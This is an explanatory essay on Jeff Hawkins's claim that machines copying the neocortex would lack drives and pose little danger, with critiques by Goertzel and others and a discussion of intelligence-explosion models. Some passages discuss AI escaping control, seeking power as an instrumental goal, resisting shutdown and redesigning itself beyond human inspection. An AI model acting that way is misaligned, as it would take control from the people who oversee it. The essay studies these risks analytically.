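# Jeff Hawkins's argument that intelligent machines need not have drives, reproduce or be dangerous

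## Jeff Hawkins and his view of the brain

Jeff Hawkins (born 1957) is an American engineer who designed the PalmPilot, one of the first successful handheld computers, and has worked since 2002 on a theory of the brain. He holds that intelligence comes from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, while fear, ambition, the wish to survive and the urge to reproduce come from older parts. Engineers who copied only the neocortex would then get a machine that understands the world but has no desires except those they deliberately gave it. From this he concludes that a hostile or runaway artificial intelligence (AI) is very unlikely. If he is right, the danger lies in how people use intelligent machines, and in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he calls for enforceable international agreements like those on chemical weapons. If he is wrong, careful builders with good intentions could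 still make a machine that works against them, and a treaty against misuse would not prevent it.

### From handheld computers to brain theory

Hawkins became interested in the brain in September 1979, when he read an issue of *Scientific American* about it. A few months earlier, he had taken a degree in electrical engineering at Cornell and started work at the chip maker Intel. In the issue's last article, Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that neuroscience had gathered data without a broad framework to make sense of them. Hawkins decided to look for that framework and then build machines based on it.

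Hawkins struggled to find an institution where he could work on a theory of the brain. Intel's chief scientist, Ted Hoff, told him that nobody would figure out how the brain works in the foreseeable future. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected his application in 1981; the researchers he met in its AI laboratory saw no need to study brains to program intelligence. Berkeley admitted him, and he began a doctorate there in 1986. Frank Werblin, who chaired the neurobiology graduate group, liked his proposal for a theory of the neocortex but knew of no professor, at Berkeley or elsewhere, whose laboratory did such work. Hawkins recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007) that he then decided to spend four years in industry to earn some money and become well enough known that scientists would listen to him.

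The four years became fourteen. He built the GRiDPad, an early tablet computer, founded Palm in 1992 and later co-founded Handspring, which made the Treo, an early smartphone. In August 2002 he opened the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, where ten full-time scientists worked only on theories of the neocortex. Three years later the institute moved to Berkeley, and Hawkins and several colleagues started Numenta, where he has developed his theory since. He told the Computer History Museum that he had wanted a working technology, not another business, because he reckoned that academic science might put 50 people to work on his ideas while Silicon Valley could put 10,000.

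This engineering aim explains why he is content to copy only part of the brain. In *Jeff Hawkins, Innovator*, a 2004 interview with internetnews.com, he imagines a machine that takes its input from weather instruments and comes to know storms and ocean currents as people know cars and buildings. It would model its world by the same mechanism as a human cortex but would not otherwise resemble a human. He also predicted that a huge industry would be built on these ideas within ten years. A huge AI industry did develop, but it was based on artificial neural networks that owe little to his theory, and in 2021 he still did not consider its products intelligent.

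His argument could therefore apply only to machines built on the neocortex's principles, or to intelligence of any kind. Hawkins does state the broader version, writing that intelligence on its own is no threat to humanity. Experiments on today's AI systems can count directly against that version, but they bear on the narrower one only to the extent that those systems share whatever feature of the neocortex is supposed to keep it free of motives.

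### The neocortex and the old brain

The human neocortex takes up about 70 percent of the brain's volume. Flattened out, it would be roughly the size of a large dinner napkin and about 2.5 millimetres thick. Hawkins calls it the organ of intelligence and credits it with nearly everything people mean by that word, such as vision, language, music, mathematics, science and engineering. He calls the rest the "old brain". It includes the brain stem, which controls breathing and digestion, and the amygdala, which contains several pea-sized clusters of cells responsible for different kinds of aggression. His first book, *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee, makes the same division and assigns blood pressure, hunger, sex, emotion and many aspects of movement to the old brain. Someone who hears a frightening noise, panics and runs is relying mostly on the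 old brain.

According to Hawkins, a crocodile has rough equivalents of the human old-brain structures but no proper neocortex, yet it cares for its young, finds its way about and behaves in quite sophisticated ways. So an animal can have a full set of wants without a neocortex. His argument about machines depends on the converse, that a neocortex can exist without wants, and no animal is an example of this. Only mammals have a neocortex, and in every one of them it grows on top of an old brain and exchanges signals with it.

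The two parts are in constant contact, and Hawkins compares them to roommates with separate agendas. He notes that no cell in the neocortex connects directly to a muscle, so it can produce movement only through older structures. A person can use the neocortex to decide to hold their breath, but once the brain stem detects that the body needs oxygen, breathing starts again regardless. The older parts also often prevail when a person tries to resist a slice of cake. The 2004 book gave the neocortex a more direct role in behaviour, describing its lowest motor area as sending fibres to the spinal cord and driving the muscles. The two accounts are anatomically compatible, since the fibres end on nerve cells in the spinal cord and not on muscle. But the later emphasis makes the neocortex seem to influence behaviour more than control it, which suits a theory in which it has no purposes of its own.

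Many neuroscientists think the division between old and new brain is far too clean. Hawkins and Blakeslee anticipated some of this criticism. They grant that the brain stem, the amygdala and the basal ganglia (clusters of cells deep in the brain) matter to the working of the human neocortex. They also grant that the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, and the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories, are important to intelligence itself. But they add that they do not want to build a person: "Being human and being intelligent are separate matters." That is a fair reply, and their argument about machines can survive an unclear boundary between old and new tissue if an engineer can separate the mechanisms of learning from those that produce drives. If learning turned out to need some of the mechanisms that produce drives, the argument would fail even if the boundary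 were clear.

### One circuit, copied many times

Hawkins took his other founding idea from Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. Anatomists already knew that the neocortex looks much the same everywhere, and that the areas for hearing resemble those for touch, language and muscle control. In a 1978 essay, "An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function", Mountcastle proposed that these areas look alike because they all perform the same operation, and that their functions differ because they have different connections. A patch of cortex connected to the eyes supports sight, one connected to the ears supports hearing, and patches connected to one another support more abstract thought.

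In Mountcastle's proposal, the repeating unit is the cortical column. Each column occupies about one square millimetre of the neocortex's surface and runs through its full thickness, so a human neocortex holds roughly 150,000 of them. A column contains about 100,000 nerve cells and 500 million connections, arranged in several hundred thinner strands called minicolumns. With few exceptions, the boundaries between columns are not visible under a microscope, so researchers infer them from how cells respond. All the cells in one column react to the same patch of skin or the same part of the retina, and cells in the neighbouring column react to a different one. In rats and mice there is one column for each whisker.

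Mountcastle did not say what a column computes. Hawkins has tried to work that out since his student days. His answer centres on prediction, both in the memory-prediction framework of 2004 and in the later Thousand Brains Theory, in which every column learns its own models of objects. The proposal that all columns do the same thing does not depend on either theory, and Hawkins gives four kinds of evidence for it.

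Hawkins begins with anatomy. He argues that an engineer could safely assume that two silicon chips with nearly identical circuits did nearly identical jobs, and that the detailed circuits of the neocortex are remarkably similar from place to place and even from rats to humans. Regions do vary in thickness, cell density and mix of cell types, and the primary visual area has extra divisions in one of its layers. Hawkins considers these differences small next to the similarities, and Mountcastle attributed them to differences in what each region connects to. Critics who reject the common circuit give the same differences more weight. Anatomy alone will not settle the dispute, because nobody has a rule for how much a circuit must vary before its function differs.

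The speed of human evolution also supports this view. Most of the expansion of the neocortex in the human line took only a few million years. Hawkins thinks this was too short a time for many complex new abilities to evolve separately, but long enough for evolution to make more copies of a circuit that already worked. The inference is reasonable but loose. Hawkins and Blakeslee allow for "a little bit of rewiring" peculiar to humans to explain language and other complex behaviour, so copying was not the only change.

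Experiments on plasticity, the capacity of brain tissue to change its function, give more direct support. Surgeons have rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and the animals developed working visual pathways there. In rats, researchers moved pieces of visual cortex, around the time of birth, to a region that normally deals with touch, and the transplanted tissue processed touch as the rats matured. Adults who were born blind use the rear of the cortex, normally a visual area, to read braille, and adults who were born deaf process visual information in areas that normally serve hearing. In all these cases the change began at birth or soon after. Adult cortex adapts less easily. A stroke in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, can destroy a person's grasp of grammar while leaving vocabulary intact.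 Regions of the cortex are therefore specialised, but the experiments suggest that they become so largely through the input they receive, within a layout of connections set by the genes.

Hawkins finds the last argument the most compelling. People write computer programs and make ice cream, and natural selection cannot have prepared them for either. Most literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds especially to letters and digits, although writing is too recent for a dedicated area to have evolved. He reasons that a brain that can learn practically anything must rely on a general method of learning. This is good evidence for such a method, but weaker evidence that the method resides in a single circuit or that the neocortex can carry it out without help from the rest of the brain.

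In 2004 Hawkins wrote flatly that Mountcastle was right. By 2021 he described the evidence for a common circuit as largely circumstantial and the idea as still somewhat controversial. The idea matters to his argument about machines because tissue that can serve sight, touch or grammar, depending on its wiring, would have nothing in its basic design about food, rank or danger. Engineers could then reproduce the design without reproducing an animal's concerns. But the four lines of evidence concern how the neocortex learns, and none of them tests this further step. An experiment on rewired ferrets, for example, cannot show whether a learning system stays free of motives once somebody puts it to work.

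### Goals, drives and three separate claims

The dispute over Hawkins's conclusion depends on the differences between drives, final goals and instrumental goals. A goal is any state of affairs that an agent works to bring about. Suppose a man comes home hungry and decides to make an omelette. His hunger is a drive, a standing tendency to seek or avoid something, and it returns every day. Eating is his final goal this evening, the thing he pursues for its own sake. He has no eggs, so he needs to drive to the shop, but first he has to find his car keys. Finding the keys is an instrumental goal, which he pursues only because it helps him achieve another goal, so he would stop looking if his wife came home with eggs.

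When a hungry man looks for his car keys, his hunger comes from evolution, but he has worked out the goal of finding the keys himself. He did so by combining his wish to eat with what he knows about shops, distances and cars, which is the kind of knowledge Hawkins assigns to the neocortex. Hawkins tends to list desires, goals and aggression together, as things that do not "magically appear" when something is intelligent. This is plausible for hunger or aggression, but less obvious for instrumental goals, which a capable planner can work out for itself once it has any final goal.

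Hawkins recommends keeping replication, motivation and intelligence separate in debates about the risks of AI. His case contains three claims, which a reader can accept or reject independently. The first, that intelligence does not bring drives, rests on the division between the neocortex and the old brain. The second is that intelligence does not bring self-replication, which means a system's making working copies of itself without human help. This claim rests on the simpler observation that bacteria multiply without any intelligence and that brains do not copy themselves, however intelligent they are.

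Hawkins also claims that there will be no intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines until people can no longer follow or control them. He argues that most knowledge comes from observation and practice, which take time however fast the machine thinks. How fast a machine improves is a separate question from what motives it has. A machine without drives might improve very quickly if its owners set it to design its successor, and a machine that learned no faster than a person might still resist being switched off.

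## 2004: the argument in On Intelligence

In the last chapter of *On Intelligence*, Hawkins first argued at length that intelligence does not bring drives. His argument rests on his theory of the neocortex from earlier in the book. If intelligence consists of predicting what comes next, a machine could apparently have it without wanting anything. But in the same theory, predictions also produce movement, which is harder to reconcile with a passive machine.

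### The memory-prediction framework

The theory began in April 1986, when Hawkins asked himself what a brain does when it understands something but does not act. Looking around his office, he imagined that a blue coffee cup he had never seen had appeared there. He would notice it at once, without checking a list of the things that belonged in the room. He concluded that his brain must be constantly predicting what he was about to see, so that anything unpredicted stood out.

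Hawkins and Blakeslee define intelligence as the capacity to remember and predict patterns in the world. To know something, in their view, is to be able to make predictions about it. They leave behaviour out of the definition because a person lying still in the dark can be intelligent. They therefore reject Alan Turing's test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Leaving behaviour out matters for the later argument about danger because it separates intelligence from action before the question of motives comes up.

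They think the neocortex mostly recalls answers instead of calculating them. One reason is that neurons are slow. As tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026) retells it, a person needs about half a second to see that a photograph shows a cat, and in that time a signal can pass through at most a hundred neurons in a row. A hundred computer instructions are barely enough to move a character across a screen. The inference looks weaker now, because artificial neural networks with a few dozen layers can recognise photographs by doing a great many simple calculations at once in each layer.

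The cortex stores patterns as sequences, which is why few people can recite the alphabet backwards. It can recall a whole pattern from part of it. It also stores relationships and leaves out most of the detail. Someone who knows a song recognises it in any key, because the memory holds the intervals between the notes. To predict the next note, the cortex combines the stored interval with the note it has just heard. If the next interval is a rising major third and the last note was C, it predicts E.

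The regions of the cortex form a hierarchy, with the senses feeding the lowest ones. Hawkins accepts Mountcastle's proposal of a common circuit, so in his account every region does the same job. A region first sorts its input into a limited number of categories, as a clerk might sort slips of coloured paper into labelled buckets even though no two slips are quite the same shade. It then looks for categories that regularly occur together, such as red, red, green, purple, orange, green. Once it recognises a sequence, it sends the region above a constant pattern of activity, which Hawkins calls the sequence's "name", until the sequence ends.

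The higher region receives the name without the details. It detects sequences in the names it receives, predicts the next one and sends the prediction down. The lower region uses the prediction to settle doubtful cases, so a slip between red and orange goes into the orange bucket if orange is due. In this way the cortex builds letters into words and words into phrases. Activity changes quickly at the bottom and slowly at the top. Cells in the first visual area change their activity each time the eyes jump, about three times a second, while some cells several stages higher stay active as long as a face is anywhere in view.

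Hawkins's main illustration is a familiar front door. Suppose somebody moves the handle an inch while the owner is out. The theory would explain what happens next roughly like this:

1. As the owner walks up to the house, a high region holds a steady pattern that stands for the front door.
2. Predictions pass down from it and become more specific at each stage. They cover how the door will look from here, how the arm will be bent when the fingers touch metal and how hard the door will be to push.
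3. The fingers close on bare wood. The region that handles touch cannot fit this into the sequence for opening the door, so it passes the unexpected pattern up.
4. The pattern keeps climbing until some region can account for it, in this case as a handle that has moved.
5. That region sends down a new prediction, and the hand shifts an inch.

If the handle had been in its usual place, the owner would have walked in without noticing any of these predictions. Hawkins contrasts this with how a programmer might approach the problem, by listing the door's properties in a database and checking each one. Nobody could list every property in advance, and he estimates that neurons would take twenty minutes to search such a list, whereas people notice the change in about two seconds.

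An appendix lists eleven testable predictions. One is that every area of the cortex should contain cells that become active before an expected event. Hawkins had already heard from Tony Zador's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor about cells in the rat's auditory cortex that fire when the rat expects a sound, even if no sound comes. Such cells are good evidence that the cortex makes predictions, but much weaker evidence for his larger claim that prediction is the cortex's primary function and the foundation of intelligence.

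### The argument of chapter 8

The last chapter, "The Future of Intelligence", gives a recipe for an intelligent machine. Engineers connect a set of senses to a hierarchical memory that works like the cortex, then train it by repeated exposure, much as people teach children, instead of programming in facts or rules. The machine does not need a humanlike body, and its parts can be in different places. For example, a security system might have sensors all over a town and its memory in a locked basement.

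Hawkins then turns to people who fear such machines. He names Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who worried that intelligent robots might escape human control and remake the Earth for their own purposes. Hawkins answers that the machines will only be tools, like cars and computers, and that intelligence will not give them special abilities to destroy property or manipulate people. He puts the fear that they will turn against their makers down to a "false analogy". People hate being enslaved, and intelligent people have tried to conquer the world, so people expect the same of intelligent machines. Written out in steps, his argument is:

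1. Intelligence is the work of the cortical algorithm, which stores patterns and predicts from them.
2. Fear, paranoia, desire and similar emotional drives come from the old brain.
3. Engineers can build a machine that runs the cortical algorithm and has no old brain.
4. People resent enslavement and seek power because of their old-brain drives.
5. Therefore an intelligent machine will not resent its work or try to take over, unless its designers take the trouble to give it humanlike emotions.

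If the division between cortex and old brain holds, a machine of this kind would lack human fear and ambition. The argument is weakest in its explanation of why people seek power, because its conclusion follows only if old-brain drives are the sole reason anything would seek it. A machine without ambition might still seek power as an instrumental goal, much as the hungry man looks for his car keys.

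The argument also needs a clearer account of where ambition comes from than the book gives. At the end of the chapter on how the cortex works, Hawkins and Blakeslee ask whether trillions of synapses could store a person's beliefs and ambitions, and suggest that readers doubt it only because they underestimate such a system. In the next chapter they write that people learn their values and moral reasoning, and that children abused by their parents may grow up expecting the world to be cruel. Hunger may well need an old brain, but if the cortex learns much of what an adult strives for, a machine trained on human examples might learn it too. Hawkins replies that a machine could understand human motives without having them, as people can understand others whose values they don't share. That seems right for a machine that only observes, but is less certain for one that acts on its predictions.

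He also sees little reason for designers to add emotions. Recreating them would be extremely difficult, and a robot butler would cost more than a human one and understand its employer less well. He expects the best uses to be in work that people find boring or that their senses cannot handle, which involves little emotion. This is a forecast about what customers will want, and it could be wrong even if the brain theory is right.

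Hawkins goes further and predicts that intelligent machines will be among the least dangerous technologies ever developed. He considers nuclear energy dangerous because one accident or misuse could kill millions, but thinks vehicles can do less harm at a time and telephones are almost wholly beneficial. He adds that people once feared steam engines, electricity and computers, but these fears faded. People often fear new technology for bad reasons, but his own example of nuclear energy shows that they sometimes have good ones. The danger from an intelligent machine would also depend on what its owners let it control. Hawkins partly recognises this, since he warns against relying too much on machines that will sometimes fail. He accepts that society may one day have to restrict their use, but thinks that day is a long way off.

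Some sympathetic readers found this part of the book thin. Bob Colwell, a former chief architect of several of Intel's Pentium processors, admired the chapters on the brain but wrote in the January 2005 issue of the magazine Computer that a chapter seemed to be missing before the discussion of machines. He compared what followed to a wild ride through someone's fantasies, and wondered whether such machines would develop personalities and whether anyone could stop them from continually evolving.

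### Speed, capacity, copying and new senses

Hawkins expected these tools to be powerful. He looked for features of the technology that could improve as quickly as memory chips had, and settled on speed, capacity, "replicability" and senses.

Hawkins expected intelligent machines to think up to a million times faster than people, because neurons work in milliseconds and silicon in nanoseconds. In ten seconds, he and Blakeslee write, such a machine could give a problem as much thought as a person could in a month. (Ten seconds multiplied by a million is actually nearly four months.) The machine would have to slow down to talk to a person, but two machines could converse at full speed.

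To estimate the capacity needed, Hawkins assumes that the human cortex has 32 trillion synapses and that two bits could represent each one. That comes to 8 trillion bytes, or about eighty of the hard drives in personal computers in 2004. Human brains had to be small enough at birth to pass through the mother's pelvis, and the body had to be able to supply them with energy. The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight and uses about 20 percent of the oxygen. Engineers face neither limit, so they could add levels to the hierarchy to let the machine recognise more abstract patterns, or enlarge each region to let it remember more detail.

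Hawkins uses "replicability" to mean that people can copy a trained memory. Every child has to learn about objects, language and society from the beginning, but a manufacturer could spend years training the memory for one smart car and then put a copy into every car it made. Developers could also exchange parts, combining one team's visual system with another's hearing, or load a new set of connections, as if turning an English speaker into a French speaker. People do the copying in all these cases, so the machines are not replicating themselves. But the copying is easy because the memory is digital, and it would be just as easy for a machine with access to the right computers.

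In his discussion of copying, Hawkins says that the makers of a smart car might freeze its memory after training, because a car that kept learning could develop bad habits or come to believe a false analogy. He therefore accepts that a machine without emotions could learn to behave in ways its makers did not want, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence elsewhere. Freezing the memory might solve this for cars, but he says that a machine for discovering mathematical proofs would have to keep learning, so its makers could not use the same precaution.

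Hawkins was most interested in giving machines new senses. Besides the weather machine that he described in interviews, he imagined one that would sense the flow of electricity across a country's power grid and predict failures. Another would have senses suited to molecules and work out how proteins fold, and others might think easily in four or more dimensions. People could also join many machines into one larger hierarchy, whose upper levels would learn to predict the thinking of the machines below. Hawkins presented these abilities as a reason to build the machines, which they are if the machines have no aims of their own, but the same abilities would make the machines hard to stop if he is wrong about their aims.

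### Would such a machine be passive?

Hawkins's account of a rat in a maze supports his conclusion well. Hunger or uncertainty, which he assigns to the old brain, makes the rat explore, and older structures move its legs and whiskers. Its cortex records what happens. The next time the rat reaches the same fork, the cortex recalls that a right turn led to cheese. A machine that did only the cortex's part would remember the maze without wanting the cheese.

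Humans are different, according to Hawkins and Blakeslee, because the human cortex has taken over most of the control of movement. A rat with a damaged motor cortex may have no noticeable problems, whereas a human with the same damage becomes paralysed. They also propose that the cortex moves an arm by first predicting the sight of it moving, and that this prediction causes the commands that make it come true. This reverses the order one might expect, in which the brain orders the arm to move and then predicts what it will see.

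The same applies to longer actions. To walk from the living room to the kitchen, a person only has to switch from the stored pattern for one room to the pattern for the other. As the new pattern passes down the hierarchy, it unfolds into detailed predictions of what the person will see and feel on the way, and into the muscle commands for walking there. Hawkins says this is goal-oriented behaviour, which he calls the holy grail of robotics, and writes that it "is built into the fabric of the cortex."

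Being in the kitchen is a goal here because the cortex represents it in advance and produces the movements that lead to it. If a chair is in the way, the unexpected sight of it travels up the hierarchy and leads to a new route. A machine built on this principle would act on its predictions as soon as engineers gave it something to move. The weather machine has no limbs, so it can only pass its forecasts to people, who decide what to do about them. But Hawkins also says that engineers could let the smart car's memory control the driving, in which case its predictions would steer the car.

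A defender of Hawkins could answer that the cortex finds the way to the kitchen but does not decide to go there. Something has to make the kitchen more attractive than the living room, and in an animal that is hunger. Without an old brain, no prediction would matter more than any other. Edge's *Caring Machines* similarly points to people who do nothing because they have lost the expectation of pleasure, and concludes that a machine unable to want or fear an outcome would do nothing either. But although wanting normally leads to action in a human brain, a machine can choose in other ways. A chess program feels nothing, yet it selects a move every turn because its programmers gave it a rule for comparing positions.

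A machine built on Hawkins's theory could acquire an aim from its training examples, even if it had no old brain and no designer had written the aim in. Like the cortex, it would predict what has usually followed in the past, so a car trained on the behaviour of careful drivers would predict careful driving and therefore drive carefully. Hawkins leaves this possibility out of his argument in chapter 8, and it became a practical matter once engineers had trained language models to predict human writing. His theory therefore gives some reason to expect that an intelligent machine would lack human emotions, but little reason to expect that it would lack aims.

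People can imagine walking to the kitchen without going, which raises another difficulty. Hawkins and Blakeslee mention this in passing, but a machine's safety could depend on what stops it from acting on what it imagines. Many neuroscientists think that the basal ganglia help select which action to take. Hawkins and Blakeslee leave these structures out of their description of the cortex because, they argue, the cortex has taken over much of what the structures did, though they admit that some scientists may disagree. An engineer who left them out might need another way to select actions, and that method would help determine the machine's priorities.

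Learning itself may need some kind of motivation. Kirkus Reviews thought the book's weakness was that it neglected how emotional and motivational circuits influence learning and memory. Even Hawkins's rat first explores the maze because it is hungry or uncertain. The programmer Rob Burke had met a similar problem with simulated creatures that learned by prediction. He reports in the blog post *on hawkins on intelligence* that their learning mechanism could not exist without a "Creativity Drive", which pushed them to test their guesses about the world. Burke needed this drive to make his creatures learn, not to make them resemble people. His simulation is only slight evidence about brains, though, and a drive to test guesses is very different from a wish for power.

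To be useful, machines may also need goals. Colwell especially liked the emphasis on intention he found in the book, and he gives the example of a guard at a school gymnasium door. A human guard told to keep outsiders out will still let the fire brigade in, because the guard understands that the real job is to protect the people inside. A computer with the same orders would probably do the wrong thing, because it has no intention of serving that unstated purpose. On this view, customers who want machines to serve them well will want machines that pursue purposes.

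### Ben Goertzel's review

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called Novamente, published a long response to the book on 7 October 2004. In Goertzel (2004), *On Biological and Digital Intelligence*, he calls the book excellent and agrees with its general philosophy that a mind is a set of patterns and could exist in a computer as well as in a brain. He finds little in the brain theory that is wrong, and most of his criticism is about what Hawkins leaves out.

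Goertzel's main complaint about Hawkins's discussion of the future of AI is that it leaves out machines that rewrite their own code. He expects that an AI clever enough to do this would probably grow exponentially more intelligent and far surpass humans. He suspects that Hawkins overlooked this because he was thinking of machines that closely resemble brains. People cannot easily observe how their own brains work, and tampering with them is usually life-threatening. A digital copy of the cortex would not have these limits, so it could gradually turn itself into something quite unlike a cortex.

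Goertzel offers no detailed argument that the growth would be exponential, and in 2008 Hawkins gave reasons to expect limits on it. But the objection has some force even if improvement is slow. Hawkins's reason for thinking a machine will lack drives is that its design comes from the cortex. That reason no longer holds once the machine has redesigned itself several times, and somebody would have to examine the new design to see whether it had drives. The machine wouldn't need an urge to improve itself in order to start, since its owners could tell it to.

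Goertzel also argues that Hawkins does not explain how a mind chooses which predictions to make. Someone standing at a front door could predict how the handle will feel, who will call tomorrow, when the paint will peel or what the house will sell for in ten years. In all but trivial cases, the number of possible predictions is enormous. A preference for simple patterns narrows the choice, but Goertzel thinks it still leaves far too many, and that a mind therefore also needs either specific goals or a built-in bias towards certain kinds of pattern, such as the one humans may inherit through their genes.

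The choice between these two answers matters a great deal for Hawkins, because no machine could be highly intelligent without goals if only goals can direct the search. If a built-in bias is enough, a machine might predict very well and still want nothing. Goertzel favours goals, but this follows partly from his definition of an intelligent system as one that achieves complex goals in complex environments. Hawkins's account of surprise provides part of an answer, since unexpected patterns climb the hierarchy and take up more of the cortex. That explains why the owner of the door attends to the handle when it has moved, but not why the owner thinks about selling the house on an ordinary day.

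Finally, Goertzel disagreed with Hawkins about how closely engineers should follow the brain. Hawkins hoped to reproduce the cortical algorithm in software. Goertzel thought the brain's algorithms were too specialised for living tissue, and that programmers would do better to take only general principles from it and find methods that suited computers. More than twenty years later, tianpan.co similarly concludes that Hawkins was right about what the brain does but almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine to do it. If engineers follow the cortex less closely, its anatomy is weaker evidence about whether their machines will have motives.

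## 2008: why Hawkins expected no runaway growth in intelligence

Goertzel had complained in 2004 that Hawkins ignored machines that rewrite their own code. Hawkins took up a similar idea in June 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technology improves too fast for people to control or foresee. He said the singularity would never happen. The speed of improvement matters for safety because a mistake about a machine's motives would be much harder to correct if machines improved quickly, as people would have less time to notice harmful aims.

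### I. J. Good's argument

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In a 1965 article he set out the argument more fully:

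1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, so machine intelligence rises explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

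Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more support. Suppose successive generations of machines improve by 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with each gain half the one before. The machines could keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good also left open how long each generation would take. An explosion needs improvements that stay large and arrive quickly, and Hawkins gave reasons to doubt both.

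### What Hawkins told the magazine

Hawkins defined the singularity as machines designing machines, with intelligence rising exponentially in a short time. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he rejected it mainly because "intelligence is largely defined by experience and training", not only by brain size or algorithms. On this view, a machine with a better design would still start out ignorant. Hawkins made this argument again in *A Thousand Brains*.

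He also argued that exponential growth consumes exponentially more matter, energy and time, and that this consumption always has limits. Computers that designed computers would eventually reach the limits of computer size and speed. People would reach the same limits anyway, and the machines would only get there "a bit faster".

Hawkins also disliked the word "singularity", which in physics means a state in which some value becomes infinite, such as the curvature of space-time at the centre of a black hole. He is right that no machine will be infinitely intelligent, but Good's argument does not require one. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the term, did not require one either. Writing in the same issue, he used it for the creation of anything with more than human intelligence. Although Hawkins rejected the singularity as he defined it, he expected one in Vinge's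 sense, saying that people would build machines more intelligent than themselves and that this "might happen quickly".

Other contributors attacked the idea on other grounds. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann 2008) treats it as the result of taking exponential technological growth to its logical conclusion. That is a sound objection to anyone who simply extends a trend line, but Good relied on feedback, in which each machine helps to make the next. In a 2017 email survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29 percent thought Good's argument likely to be broadly correct, 50 percent thought it unlikely and the rest put the chances at about even.

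### Training takes time, but copying does not

A medical school has to train every surgeon from the beginning, but people can copy a trained machine, as Hawkins had pointed out in 2004. If a company takes a year to train a machine to do AI research and owns enough computers to run 10,000 copies, it will have 10,000 researchers at the end of that year. The need for training delays only the first of them, because the rest are copies.

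Ten thousand copies of one researcher would all know the same things, so they would be less useful than 10,000 people with different backgrounds. To learn anything new they would need more experience, but they could gain it at the same time. A thousand copies working for one day would gain nearly three years of experience between them, and developers already train language models on many attempts in parallel. How much this helps depends on how well engineers can combine what the copies learn.

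Some knowledge takes a fixed time to acquire, however many learners there are. Nobody can find out in less than five years whether a drug keeps patients well for five years. Hawkins's argument is therefore strong for medicine and much of physical science, but weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Researchers change the training method, train a small model and measure the result, and more computers let them try more changes at once. AI research also matters most to Good's argument, since his machines need to improve only at designing machines.

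Training a large model can still take months, and a company has a limited number of computers. The time needed to gain experience in AI research therefore depends largely on resources, so Hawkins's argument about limits is relevant here.

### A ceiling does not set the speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a simple formula for comparing views about how fast a machine could improve:

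rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the machine supplies most of it, every gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain. Good expected this feedback to dominate, while Hawkins in effect argued that recalcitrance would be high and keep rising.

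A small model shows what follows from a limit. Let I be the machine's ability, with 1 as the ability of the human team that builds it. If the machine does the work and recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows in proportion to itself:

dI/dt = rI

This is exponential growth, where r sets the speed. To add a ceiling K, multiply by a term that shrinks to zero as the machine approaches it:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K)

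The table takes r as 0.693 a year, which makes ability double every year when there is no ceiling.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 10.0 |

Hawkins is right that growth stops in the last two columns. But for the first five years, a machine with a ceiling of 1,000 improves almost exactly as fast as one with no ceiling. By the fifth year, the machine would be about thirty times as able as its makers, and an observer could not tell from its progress that a limit existed. The ceiling also does not determine how quickly the machine approaches it. With a ceiling of 1,000, the machine needs about ten doublings to get halfway, which takes fifty years if ability initially doubles every five years, and ten months if it initially doubles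 every month.

The same model can test Hawkins's claim that self-improving machines would reach the same place only a bit faster. Suppose a human team does all the work and its effort never grows, so that dI/dt = r(1 − I/K). With a ceiling of 10, the team gets halfway there in about eight and a half years and a self-improving machine in a little over three, which is fairly described as "a bit faster". With a ceiling of 1,000, the team takes about a thousand years and the machine takes ten. These numbers are only illustrations, because real teams grow and get better tools, and there is no agreed scale on which one mind is ten times as intelligent as another. But they do show that Hawkins's claim depends on the ceiling being low, and he argued only that a ceiling exists.

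Hawkins's own estimates suggest the physical limits are high. In 2004 he expected silicon to run up to a million times faster than neurons, in machines that did not have to fit inside a skull. He is right that speed and size are not the same as intelligence, but he gave no reason to think intelligence stops rising soon after it passes the human level.

A better objection to Good is that improvement may get harder at every step, long before the machine reaches a physical limit. If this difficulty, called recalcitrance, doubles whenever intelligence doubles, it cancels out the machine's extra effort, and intelligence rises at a constant rate instead of exploding. *Why AI may not foom* makes a related case for smooth exponential growth or something slower. If a machine were only as effective as all the world's AI researchers combined, it would progress at the rate they do and might take decades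 to double its intelligence. Unlike a distant physical limit, rising difficulty would show up early, and researchers can look for it in the progress of real AI companies.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

By late 2026, AI systems were already helping to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October to study internal data and interview about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup close to 1.3 or 3 times.

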